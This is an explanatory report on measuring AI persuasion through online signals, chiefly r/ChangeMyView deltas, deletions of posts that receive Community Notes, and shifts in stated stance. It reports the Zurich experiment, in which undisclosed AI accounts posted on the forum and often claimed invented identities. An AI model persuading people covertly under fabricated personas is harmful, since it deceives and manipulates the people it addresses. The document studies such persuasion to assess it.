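# Belief-change signals on online platforms as measurements of AI persuasion

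## What persuasion is and what a platform can record of it

Persuasion is a change in what a person believes or favours, caused by someone else's message. Researchers who study how well AI systems persuade usually recruit people, show them a message and ask for their opinion. A smaller group works with platform signals, which are traces of people's ordinary use of a website that a researcher can read as evidence that someone changed their mind. The best-known signal comes from r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit where a person, called the original poster or OP, posts a view and invites others to argue against it. Those who do are called challengers. If a comment changes the OP's view, wholly or in part, the OP awards it a mark called a delta.

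Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum without telling its members. The team's summary of the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), includes an example thread in which the OP argued that teachers in high-demand subjects should earn more than their colleagues. A challenger answered that all teachers are teachers, and asked why schools should not raise pay for everyone. The OP replied "Good argument," agreed that all teachers should earn enough to make the jobs competitive, and awarded a delta. The team counted exchanges of this form. It did not mark which replies in the thread came from its AI accounts, but a second diagram shows the AI system drafting an answer to the same post. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* that the accounts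 posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

It is hard to say what was measured in such a case, or even what this OP changed their mind about. Paying every teacher well is compatible with paying physics teachers more, and the OP never withdraws the original claim in the condensed text that the team published.

### Belief, attitude, stance and behaviour

"Changing one's mind" can mean several things in everyday speech. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe belief as the state of regarding something as true, which typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. People hold most of their beliefs without actively thinking about them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a belief can presumably change without the person noticing, in which case no delta will record the change.

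In psychology, an attitude is a leaning for or against something. Eagly and Chaiken's 1993 book *The Psychology of Attitudes* describes it as an inner tendency, distinct from the responses that express it. Attitudes also differ from beliefs. Someone who believes that higher pay would attract more physics teachers may also favour higher pay for them, and can keep that attitude after losing the belief. Persuasion studies often ask how far people agree with a policy, which mixes beliefs with attitudes.

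A stance is the position for or against something that a text expresses. Stance detection software, the subject of *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (2024), estimates from a text where its author stands on a target such as a policy or a claim. The author may privately hold a different view. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared tweets with survey answers from 1,129 Twitter users in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*. Five of the researchers read tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and judged where each user stood. Leaving neutral survey answers aside, about 30% of the users who seemed to favour vaccines or masks had given the opposite answer in a survey. Some of these users had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, having resisted vaccines early on and later tweeted about getting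 one. But time does not explain all of the mismatch, because two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, regardless of the time between them.

People's behaviour can differ from what they favour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions. The conversations increased both support for the petitions and the number of signatures, but the versions of the AI that most increased support were not the ones that most increased signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 data points, this estimate is imprecise, but a second study with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation.

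Awarding a delta is a behaviour, since someone types a mark. The explanation the OP writes with it expresses a stance. The OP's belief can only be inferred from the mark and the explanation.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Suppose the OP's belief did change. To call that persuasion is also to make a claim about its cause, which statisticians express with two outcomes for each person. Let Y(1) stand for what the person believes after meeting the message, say as agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Let Y(0) stand for what the same person would have believed at the same moment without it. The persuasive effect is the average difference across a group of people:

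persuasive effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, who either met the message or did not.

Suppose an OP opens a thread at 80 and is at 50 when awarding a delta to an AI account. If the other challengers in the thread would have brought the OP down to 55 on their own, then Y(1) − Y(0) is 50 − 55, and the AI moved the OP by only 5 points, not 30. The starting value of 80 would equal Y(0) only if the OP's view would have stayed at 80 without the AI's comment, and people who post on r/ChangeMyView invite others to change their views. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) found in *Winning Arguments* that OPs who awarded at least one delta in a thread awarded 1.5 on average, so more than one challenger can often claim part of the same change of view.

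A recorded change of mind therefore supplies at most Y(1), and only coarsely, because a delta records that a view shifted but not how far. The OP also names the comment responsible, which is some evidence of its effect, but this relies on the OP's own guess at Y(0), made in the middle of an argument.

A message can include a claimed identity as well as an argument. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments that the Zurich accounts posted, and about 43% contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. When an OP read one of these comments, Y(1) reflects the response to both the argument and the invented identity.

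### How experiments fill the gap

Researchers use random assignment to deal with the missing Y(0). If people are randomly assigned to receive a message or not, the two groups will be similar on average, so researchers can use the average belief of those who did not receive it to estimate the average Y(0).

A survey experiment does this with recruited, usually paid participants, who receive a randomly chosen message or conversation and report their attitudes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rate the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the study used their later ratings to estimate Y(0).

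Some control groups don't show how much people's opinions would have changed without an argument. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked people to rate a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rate it again. In the control condition, people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This is evidence that people didn't automatically agree with whatever they had just read. But it doesn't show how much the same people's views on a topic like ethical guidelines for space exploration would have changed between two ratings if they had read no argument in between.

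A field experiment assigns treatments at random in an everyday setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. The setting was only partly everyday, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of that group. The researchers still included these people in the analysis, so they estimated an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not people received it. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers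 spread.

Dropping the people the treatment never reached would have biased the comparison, because people who chat with an AI about jobs and money differ from people who do not. If the assignment changed nothing for the people the treatment never reached, the average effect on the others is roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small.

### How estimates go wrong

Without random assignment, a pattern that looks like persuasion can be produced by a confounder, something that affects both which message a person sees and whether the signal appears. Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Arriving early may help, or experienced debaters may watch the forum closely and get there first, in which case their experience explains both the early arrival and the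 delta. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only first-time challengers, early entrants still did better, which suggests that experience is not the full explanation. Other confounders remain possible, and Tan and colleagues did not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings.

Selection bias arises when the people or cases counted differ systematically from those of interest. Original posters on r/ChangeMyView have accepted in advance that they may be wrong, so the share who award a delta probably overstates how often the same arguments would move someone who never asked for a debate. On other platforms the bias may run in the opposite direction. Joseph and colleagues concluded that people seem to tweet only once they have made up their minds. If so, a researcher who looks for wavering on Twitter would underestimate how much of it occurs.

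Post-treatment bias comes from dropping or sorting cases by something that happened after the treatment and may depend on it. The Zurich team commented on 1,061 posts, discarded those that were later deleted, and analysed the remaining 478. If an unwelcome reply made an OP more likely to delete the post, the AI failed more often in the discarded threads than in the remaining ones, and the analysis overstates how persuasive it was.

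An estimate can avoid all of these errors and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. If an OP awards a delta only to end a tiresome argument politely, it is counted as a changed mind even though the OP's belief hasn't changed.

### Three families of signal

Deltas are a kind of explicit acknowledgement, in which a person states publicly that a reply changed their view. In a retraction or correction, a person deletes or amends an earlier post after seeing an objection to it. A researcher or a program infers a stance shift by comparing what a person wrote at different times.

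In that last family, the person doesn't have to announce anything. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) uses 18 threads from r/ChangeMyView with 5,958 commenting users. A classifier scores each comment from 0, for refuting the OP's view, to 1, for affirming it, so a user's successive comments give a record of their position over time. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) does something similar with conversations between people and AI models. GPT-4.1 read each exchange and labelled whether the user's next message had moved towards agreement with a motion, towards disagreement, or not at all. Such methods can cover anyone who writes at least twice, including the many people who would never award a delta. However, they rely on a model's reading of the text instead of the person's own word, and the gap that Joseph and colleagues found between tweets and survey answers applies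 to that reading in full.

### Why evaluators want these signals

AI developers and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute study how persuasive AI models are, partly because people could use a very persuasive model for disinformation campaigns or fraud. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, and the researchers who run them acknowledge the drawbacks. Participants are paid, know that researchers are observing them, and have to attend to the message to finish the task. Anthropic said that some of its participants may have wanted to appear persuadable and so reported larger shifts. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that their petition experiments held participants' attention to a degree that ordinary encounters with AI may not.

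Velez and colleagues add that a survey experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun, and that few such conversations begin in everyday use. They also say surveys might understate the danger, because a participant talks once with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas an assistant that someone already trusts could return to a subject for weeks.

A Reddit thread only partly avoids these problems. Tan and colleagues valued r/ChangeMyView because it let them study persuasion in practice, "without elicitation", and they accepted giving up laboratory control in return. But OPs also have an audience of challengers and moderators, and they cannot simply ignore what they read, because the forum's rules require them to engage promptly with their challengers.

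The same three questions therefore apply to a delta and a survey rating: whether a mind changed (construct validity), whether this message caused the change (internal validity), and whether the result holds for other people and settings (external validity). A good answer to one does not answer the others. An experiment that randomly assigned AI replies to some posts and left others alone could show that the replies cause deltas, but random assignment alone could not show that deltas mark changed beliefs, or that someone who had never asked for an argument would have responded the same way.

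## The delta on r/ChangeMyView as a record of changed minds

Whether a delta marks a changed belief depends partly on the forum's rules for the people who award one. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) quotes the rules of that time, which required the original poster to hold the posted view personally, explain the reasoning behind it in at least 500 characters, be open to changing it, and be available to start answering replies within three hours. Anyone who replied directly to the post had to challenge at least one aspect of the view, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question.

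When a comment changes an original poster's view, the poster replies to it with the Greek letter delta or "!delta" and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot monitors the forum for these replies and, according to *Change My Frame* (2024), awards the deltas automatically. It also keeps a public leaderboard of the users with the most deltas. The Next Web (2019) reported that this "deltaboard" sits in the sidebar next to each post, where challengers can easily check their rank.

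The bot responds to a typed mark and cannot check what the OP believes. The written explanation is better evidence, since an OP who can say which argument worked, and on what point, has at least thought about it. But Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) say in *ARGUS* that an explanation "usually" comes with the delta, not always, and researchers tend to reduce the exchange to a yes or no for each comment. Users other than the OP can also award deltas, but Tan and colleagues counted only those that OPs gave in their own threads.

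### What the rules count as a change

Even a small change of view qualifies for a delta. Under the version of the rule that Musi and colleagues quote, users should award one if they have "acknowledged/hinted" that their view has changed "in some way". An OP therefore types the same symbol whether they abandon a view or add one exception to it. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *suggestion implement a change my view feature*, proposed copying the system there and raised the idea of separate big and little deltas, which would partly record how much a view had changed.

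Openness to change is harder to enforce than the length of a post. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Venire* that the forum allows even offensive views "as long as the poster is open to having their mind changed". By implication, an OP who is closed to persuasion breaks the rules, but moderators can judge this only from what the OP writes. Another rule forbids challengers from accusing anyone in the thread of being unwilling to change their view. Moderators also apply the rules inconsistently. In an earlier study that Koshy and colleagues cite, two moderators reviewing the same old comment disagreed 13% of the time, and moderators' verdicts differed from the original decision 26% of the time. An OP who is unsure how a moderator will read the thread can award a delta to look open-minded.

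The forum also has a rule against misusing deltas, which *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, abbreviates as "No delta abuse or misuse". The rule suggests that moderators had met or expected deltas that were not genuine, but it doesn't show how common they are. Tan and colleagues note that some of the forum's rules did not yet exist when it opened in 2013, so a delta from that year may reflect different expectations from one given in 2025.

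### The dataset behind most delta research

Many studies of deltas use the data that Tan and colleagues released in 2016. Their main set contains 18,363 discussions from January 2013 to early May 2015, with 12,351 OPs and almost 70,000 participants. They held out another 2,263 discussions, from the following four months, to test their models. Musi and colleagues used threads from this collection, as did Nabhani and colleagues, so studies that appear separate often draw on the same OPs and deltas.

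Tan and colleagues also found that a little back-and-forth between a challenger and the OP was associated with a higher chance of a delta, but that the chance fell in longer exchanges. Among challengers who had written five replies in an exchange with the OP, about one in 3,000 won a delta. None of the 129 who had written six or more did. An exchange may run long because the OP has not given way in the early rounds, so these figures do not show that long arguments put people off. Persistence may even help up to a point. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared the all-time top earners of deltas with equally active users and found that the top earners wrote longer comments, cited more outside evidence and engaged in more back-and-forth.

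Tan and colleagues next tested whether wording could predict which replies won deltas. They paired replies to the same post that used similar vocabulary, only one of which had won a delta, and trained models to pick the winner. Guessing would be right half the time. On held-out discussions, a model using only the words in each reply was right 59.6% of the time, while one that compared each reply's wording with the original post's was right 65.1% of the time. The most useful clue was the overlap in vocabulary between reply and post, and replies with less overlap did better. Because both replies in a pair addressed the same OP, the models could not succeed merely by identifying OPs who were easy to persuade.

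Tan and colleagues found it much harder to predict from the original post alone whether its author would award any delta. Their model had an AUC of 0.54, which means that, given a random OP who awarded a delta and a random OP who did not, it would rate the first as more persuadable 54% of the time, when chance is 50%. In a pilot study, people who tried to choose between two such posts did no better than chance. The researchers found some weak patterns (OPs who later changed their view wrote in a more organised and less intense way), but a post evidently carries little information about how firmly its author holds the view. Someone comparing delta rates between two sets of threads therefore cannot tell from the posts whether one set had more persuadable OPs.

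These results show that deltas are not random, since some features of a reply predict them. But features of a reply would also predict deltas if OPs gave them to replies they found well put without changing their minds. Tan and colleagues, who disclaim causal conclusions, defined success as receiving a delta and did not test deltas against another measure of belief.

### Reversals, modifications and concessions

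Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, divide the changes that can follow an argument into three grades. In a full reversal, the OP explicitly abandons the original view. In a modification, the OP revises or qualifies it. In a concession, the OP acknowledges good points without fully changing their mind. They did not count the deltas in each grade, and their statistical analysis treats all deltas alike. Published examples suggest that the grades are real but hard to tell apart.

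Nabhani and colleagues reproduce part of a thread whose OP called "be yourself" a totally useless piece of advice. A challenger replied that several people had given him this advice before it finally "clicked", and that he then began to act more naturally on dates. The OP answered "you have changed my view" and pointed to the challenger's example. The OP may have only modified the view, although the answer reads as a full reversal. A single success story is enough to refute "totally useless", and the OP could still think the advice is useless for most people.

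In the Zurich experiment's thread about teachers' pay, the change of view is closer to a modification, because the original poster widened the claim to all teachers instead of abandoning it.

A delta can also mark a concession, as in an example that Koshy and colleagues used to explain deltas to crowd workers. The OP had posted that Taylor Swift is an average musician. A challenger described her long tour, her 11 studio albums and her support for other artists. The OP replied "I can appreciate that", praised Swift for avoiding online drama and keeping her life private, added that they still didn't really like the music "like that", and awarded a delta. The OP never said that she is a better than average musician. Musi and colleagues compare the delta rule to a principle from argumentation theory that someone who fails to defend a standpoint must retract it. This OP retracted nothing, but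 their opinion of Swift as a person may well have risen, and the delta rule arguably covers that because it requires only a change "in some way".

The OP begins the same reply by saying that "someone else" had already made the point about Swift's personality, then gives the delta to the challenger who wrote about it at more length. A researcher who counts deltas would credit the challenger's comment with an effect that the OP partly attributes to the earlier one.

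Some OPs begin to change their minds before they post. In a radio interview, WVTF's *change my view on reddit helps people challenge their own opinions* (2017), an OP named Liz Weeks recalled telling her mother that cash was the most useful Christmas present she could get. Her mother took it badly, and Weeks wondered whether her view was wrong before she turned to the forum. A delta from an OP in this position may mark a sincere change of belief that the challenger only partly caused.

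### Deltas without a changed belief

An OP loses nothing by awarding a delta, and the challenger gains something. One of the forum's moderators described the reward as "some internet points" in a letter published in *change my view* (Caplan, 2015). An OP can therefore award a delta to thank a challenger for a thoughtful reply. Once the OP has written something gracious, such as "fair point", the challenger has grounds to expect a delta under the rule about hinting at a change, and refusing may seem ungenerous.

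Forum norms also encourage OPs to award deltas. In most arguments people lose face by giving in, and a forum has to remove that penalty to get honest deltas. r/ChangeMyView seems to have done this for some members. Brett Johnson, one of its highest scorers, said in Boing Boing's *Change My View* (2018) that the forum was the first place he had found where people could show a willingness to change course without seeming weak. Removing the penalty should lead people to admit sincere changes they would hide elsewhere, but it could also lead to insincere deltas if OPs come to enjoy being seen as open-minded.

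Challengers also respond to the rewards. The rules let them dispute any aspect of the OP's view, so a challenger who wants points can target an overstatement or a missing exception, which is easier than refuting the main claim. The OP may award such a delta honestly, but it is weak evidence that their position on the issue has changed. Winning a delta also raises the challenger's standing in the thread, which may affect later replies.

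OPs might also award insincere deltas because of crowd pressure, but there is some evidence against this. Tan and colleagues found that OPs were more likely to award a delta when more challengers took part, which might mean that OPs give in to numbers. So they compared branches of a discussion in which the challengers were mostly pressing the same argument. Among branches with the same number of replies, those with one challenger led to deltas more often than those with several, the opposite of what one would expect if OPs were giving in to numbers. They add that weak arguments may attract more challengers, so the result is suggestive at best.

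The evidence on courtesy is mixed. Freeborn and colleagues used a language model to label replies for ten rhetorical strategies. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy tended to receive more deltas, and replies that attacked the other side's assumptions or arguments tended to receive fewer. Musi and colleagues had looked for concessions of the form "you are right, but" and found them about equally common in winning and losing replies. These results may not conflict, because the two studies defined concession differently and Musi and colleagues compared replies on similar topics within the same discussion. If Freeborn and colleagues are right, people may listen more carefully to someone who is kind to them and then change their minds, or they may award a delta for the kindness itself. We can't tell which from the delta alone. This matters when the challenger is an AI model, since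 an unfailingly courteous model could collect more deltas than a blunt human without persuading more people.

Freeborn and colleagues argue that deltas understate how often views change, because an OP may shift slightly, privately or only some days later and never mark it. That is surely true of some OPs. But the argument deals only with missing deltas, and the total also depends on how many OPs award one without having changed their minds. Let c be the share of comments that really change the OP's view, s the share of those comments that receive a delta, and f the share of all other comments that receive one anyway. Then:

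delta rate per comment = s × c + f × (1 − c)

How much f matters depends on how rare deltas are, which depends on what one counts. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers nine years of posts on social and political topics. Of 3,690,687 comments, 38,165 received a delta from the OP, or about 1%. Another 504,550 received an answer from the OP but no delta, so the delta rate among comments the OP answered was about 7%. The rate per post is far higher. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023), about 47% of the posts studied ended with at least one delta.

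Because only 1% of comments receive a delta, even a few deltas given out of politeness can substantially distort the rate. Suppose that 8 of 1,000 comments change the OP's view, and that OPs give deltas to 5 of these and leave 3 unmarked. They also give deltas to 5 of the other 992 comments because the replies were friendly or well written. The total of 10 deltas matches the observed rate of 1%, but half of them are false and the total overstates the number of changed minds. Those false deltas went to only 0.5% of the unpersuasive comments. Nobody has measured this share, f, on r/ChangeMyView, so the claim that the delta rate is a conservative estimate remains an assumption.

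### What people did in the following year

Researchers can test deltas against what OPs do afterwards instead of relying on what they say. Petruzzellis and colleagues took posts on social and political topics from the seven years starting in 2013 and tracked the people who wrote them across 51 political and social forums on Reddit, comparing the year before each post with the year after. They counted someone as having "left" a forum if that person commented there before the post but not after, and as having "joined" it if the reverse was true. The final data covered about 29,000 people, slightly under half of whom had awarded a delta.

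Their first comparison was with users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. r/ChangeMyView posters are much more active on Reddit than r/AskReddit users, so the researchers matched the two groups on a propensity score, which summarised each person's activity overall and in the 51 forums, and how long they had used Reddit. The r/ChangeMyView posters were more likely to join or leave forums, with an odds ratio of 1.511. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For instance, if 40% of the r/AskReddit group had changed forums, an odds ratio of 1.511 would mean that about 50% of the r/ChangeMyView group had done so.

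This number covers everyone who posted on r/ChangeMyView, whether or not they awarded a delta, so it does not measure the effect of a changed mind. Petruzzellis and colleagues also compared posters who awarded a delta with those who did not, and found that overall the two groups joined and left political forums at similar rates. They conclude that posting on r/ChangeMyView is associated with a larger change in behaviour than declaring a changed opinion is. People probably post there when they are already rethinking their politics or taking more interest in it, and matching on past activity would not remove that difference.

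But in seven of the 51 forums, people who had awarded a delta were significantly more likely to join or leave than people who had not, even after a strict correction for running many tests. Most of the seven are satire and meme forums, including r/PoliticalHumor and r/LateStageCapitalism. Across all 51, the gap between delta-givers and others tended to be larger in forums that used more of the dramatic language typical of satire and propaganda, with a correlation of 0.46 for leaving and 0.39 for joining.

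Delta-givers moved both into and out of most of these forums, so the results do not show them moving towards any political side. The exception was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which people who had awarded a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave. Petruzzellis and colleagues caution that Reddit quarantined and then banned this forum, which might explain the result. But a ban removes everyone, so it could produce a gap between the two groups only if they differed in some other way, such as when they posted or how they reacted to the quarantine. Another possible explanation is that delta-givers were less attached to the forum to begin with.

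The researchers also trained a model to predict which forums a person would join or leave from the text of their r/ChangeMyView post. It did almost as well as a model that used the person's full history in the 51 forums, with an average precision of 0.20 against 0.23. They interpreted this as a link between the topic on which someone changed their mind and what they did next. But they trained and tested the model only on people who had awarded a delta. A post about gun laws might predict a new interest in gun forums just as well if its author had not changed their mind.

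Petruzzellis and colleagues call their findings observational and do not claim that changing an opinion caused anyone to change forums. The lack of an overall difference is not strong evidence against deltas as a record of changed minds. Someone who changes their mind about speed limits has no reason to stop commenting on the news. Some people who awarded no delta may also have changed their minds without saying so, which would make the groups look alike. And the measure of leaving is crude, since a person who commented once in a forum one year and not at all the next counts as having left. Still, if deltas usually marked deep changes in political outlook, one would expect some sign of this across 51 political forums over a year, and Petruzzellis and colleagues found it in only a few forums.

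### Whether the change lasts

A delta is time-stamped, but the OP may go on thinking long afterward, and the discussion often continues. Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, studied 3,051 posts from Tan and colleagues' collection. Posts where the OP's view changed had on average about 58 replies before a challenger received a delta and about 34 after. The OP may read those later replies, and some may revive doubts about the argument that earned the delta.

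Nobody appears to have asked OPs weeks or months later whether they still held the new view. A follow-up would need to include OPs who awarded no delta, because some of them may have changed their minds slowly. The nearest substitute is the year of forum activity that Petruzzellis and colleagues examined, which shows where people commented but doesn't record what they thought. When the study came out in 2023, they knew of no earlier work that had used r/ChangeMyView to examine how online debates affect people's later behaviour.

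Researchers interviewed 15 members of the forum for *Designing for Civil Conversations*, a study whose abstract Sugar shared on a mailing list for internet researchers. But their aim was to learn which design features and social norms allow the community to work well, and whether other platforms could copy them.

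## Deleted posts, corrected posts and shifts in stated opinion

Most websites have no equivalent of the delta, so researchers have to look for other signs that someone changed their mind. The person may delete or correct their post after somebody objects to it, or start arguing for a different position.

### Why people delete posts

Through Community Notes, volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) can propose a short note that adds context to a misleading post. Other volunteers rate the note, and an algorithm turns the ratings into a helpfulness score, which rises when people who usually disagree find the note helpful. If the score reaches 0.4, X shows the note beneath the post to everyone. Otherwise only the volunteers can see it.

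*The most effective online fact-checkers?*, a University of Rochester article about research on the system, reproduces a post about an iPhone option that lets only the caller hang up. The note beneath the post said that the option was not real and that another user had come up with it as a concept.

If the author had then deleted the post, that alone wouldn't show that their belief had changed. Their belief would have changed if they had thought the option was real and learned from the note that it didn't exist. But an author who had known all along that it was a joke might delete the post out of embarrassment, because strangers were calling it a lie. Authors might also delete a post without changing their minds because they worry that X will punish the account, see no point in keeping a post that people have stopped sharing, or clear out their old posts every few months.

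*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2025) uses a regression discontinuity design at the 0.4 threshold to estimate how much public notes increase deletion. A post whose note scored 0.41 should closely resemble one whose note scored 0.39, except that everyone can see the first note. If users delete posts noticeably more often just above the threshold than just below it, displaying the note publicly is probably the reason. The researchers analysed 264,600 posts from June to August 2024 and from January and February 2025. The University of Rochester reports that users were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note stayed hidden.

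A 32% increase means that about 100 of every 132 deletions of posts with public notes would have happened anyway. The notes caused the other 32, or roughly a quarter, but nobody can tell whether a note caused any particular deletion.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) reports a larger effect from a similar design. The odds of deletion were 103% higher for posts with public notes, or nearly twice the probability if deletion is uncommon. The data didn't show whether authors deleted their posts before or after the note appeared. If some authors deleted a post before enough volunteers had rated its note, those posts may have ended up below the threshold, making the true effect larger than the estimate.

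Routine clean-up should be about equally common on both sides of the threshold, so the comparison removes it. The comparison doesn't remove embarrassment, fear of punishment or lost reach, because a public note can cause all three. The loss of reach can be large. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. An author who isn't one of the volunteers sees the note only if it crosses the threshold, when everyone else can see it too. An increase in deletions could therefore come from what the author learned from the note or from the author knowing that others could see it.

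In the journal version of *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, Gao and colleagues attribute the deletions mainly to posters' concern for their reputation and to social pressure. In the conference version, they add that posters responded mainly to the post's influence on people who had already engaged with it, rather than on people who might see it later. Verified users, who tend to have more of a reputation to lose, were particularly quick to delete.

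Rui told the university that retracting a post is like admitting a mistake. It can also be a way to avoid admitting one, since the author doesn't have to explain the deletion. A published correction is better evidence of a changed belief because the author explains what was wrong, much as an OP's explanation is better evidence than the delta itself. But these studies count deletions, so someone who accepted the note, left the post up and added a correction underneath would count as unmoved.

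### What corrected authors do next

If a correction changed what an author believes, one might expect the author to post differently afterwards. The evidence on this is mixed.

In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025) studied the fact-checks that Agence France-Presse (AFP) produced as a Facebook partner. For 18 months they recorded the stories that AFP's fact-checkers proposed at their daily meetings, then compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it did not check. Publishing a fact-check more than doubled the deletion of posts about a story. Users who had posted about fact-checked stories also became less likely to share misinformation later.

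The news site Indicator explains that Facebook's owner, Meta, put prominent labels on posts that fact-checkers had rated false and used the rating as a signal to limit their distribution. A user who shared less misinformation afterwards may have believed less of it, or may have wanted to avoid another penalty.

Researchers cannot always tell who deleted a Facebook post. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 fact-checking articles by 16 of Meta's partners in eight European and Latin American countries. The false content had disappeared in about 30% of cases, but she could not establish whether Facebook or the people who posted it had removed it. If Facebook removed it, the deletion is not evidence of the poster's opinion.

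*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) found no such improvement on X. The study followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, comparing 29,049 posts that received a public note with 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. After their first public note, users posted about as much as the comparison group (estimated difference −0.1%, 95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). They also posted no fewer misleading posts, as judged by a GPT model, although for most accounts the researchers checked this over only four days on each side of the note. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand increased their posting by about 10%.

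Chuai and colleagues also compared authors who deleted a post that had received a note with authors who kept theirs, and found no significant difference in how much they posted afterwards. This is limited evidence that authors didn't learn from the notes, because the comparison measures the number of posts and not their accuracy. Someone can accept that an iPhone option doesn't exist and still post about phones every day. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe whether authors noticed or accepted the notes.

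The two platforms differ in too many ways to say why the results conflict, but Facebook's penalties are one possible explanation. If they are the cause, misinformation on Facebook fell in response to enforcement, and a researcher would be wrong to read the fall as persuasion, even though it is the case that most resembles persuasion.

### Corrections written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that write Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, found that their own AI writer alone produced 52% of the notes that X showed publicly in June 2026. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had only AI-written ones. Studies of how people respond to notes on their posts therefore now partly measure how they respond to AI. These people may not know that AI wrote the note, because X puts the AI label on the note's own page and on the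 form that volunteers use to rate it.

The field data on these notes mostly concern the volunteers who rate them. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. On average, volunteers across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more helpful than the human notes, by about ten percentage points among those in the political centre.

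Yet X publicly showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker explain that AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When they counted only ratings from volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

A helpful rating shows that a volunteer approves of a note. It doesn't show that the note changed the volunteer's mind, let alone the mind of the person who wrote the post. To find out how people who write the posts respond, researchers could apply the threshold method to AI notes alone and compare deletions just above and just below 0.4. Comparing AI notes with human ones would be harder because the AI writer that Miller and colleagues built uses a model to pick the posts on which a note is most likely to succeed. A higher deletion rate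 after its notes might therefore reflect the choice of posts rather than the notes themselves.

X users can also tag Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to ask whether a post is true, and Grok answers publicly. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1,671,841 such requests in English, made to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Chatbot replies reach many posts that Community Notes misses. In *Asking Grok* (2026), only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about received a proposed note.

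But Grok's replies have no threshold that would separate similar posts into two groups. Users choose which posts to question, and the author of a questioned post may already be thinking of deleting it. The first of these two datasets records who asked for fact-checks on X and what the chatbots answered. The same research included a separate survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether the fact-checks change beliefs, and reading AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate.

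The choice of which exchanges to study can also hide agreement. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 corrections that used Grok with 50 that people wrote themselves, and includes a correction only if somebody replied to it. That makes sense for studying hostility, but a study of persuasion that did the same would leave out anyone who accepted a correction without replying.

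Deletions also capture persuasion in only one direction, against the post. Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that X does not give such notes the status needed for public display. If Grok tells an author that a post is right, the author may become more confident in it but has no reason to delete it.

### Measuring a shift in stance

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on deletions can compare what someone wrote before and after an event, such as a reply from an AI account. The usual procedure goes like this:

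1. Choose a topic and a period on each side of the event, and collect everything the user posted on that topic in both periods.
2. Have a person or a program classify each post, for instance as +1 if it favours a policy, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it does neither.
3. Average the scores within each period.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.
5. Do the same for similar users who did not experience the event, and subtract their average change.

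Without the last step, news that turned everyone against the policy would look like the work of the AI account.

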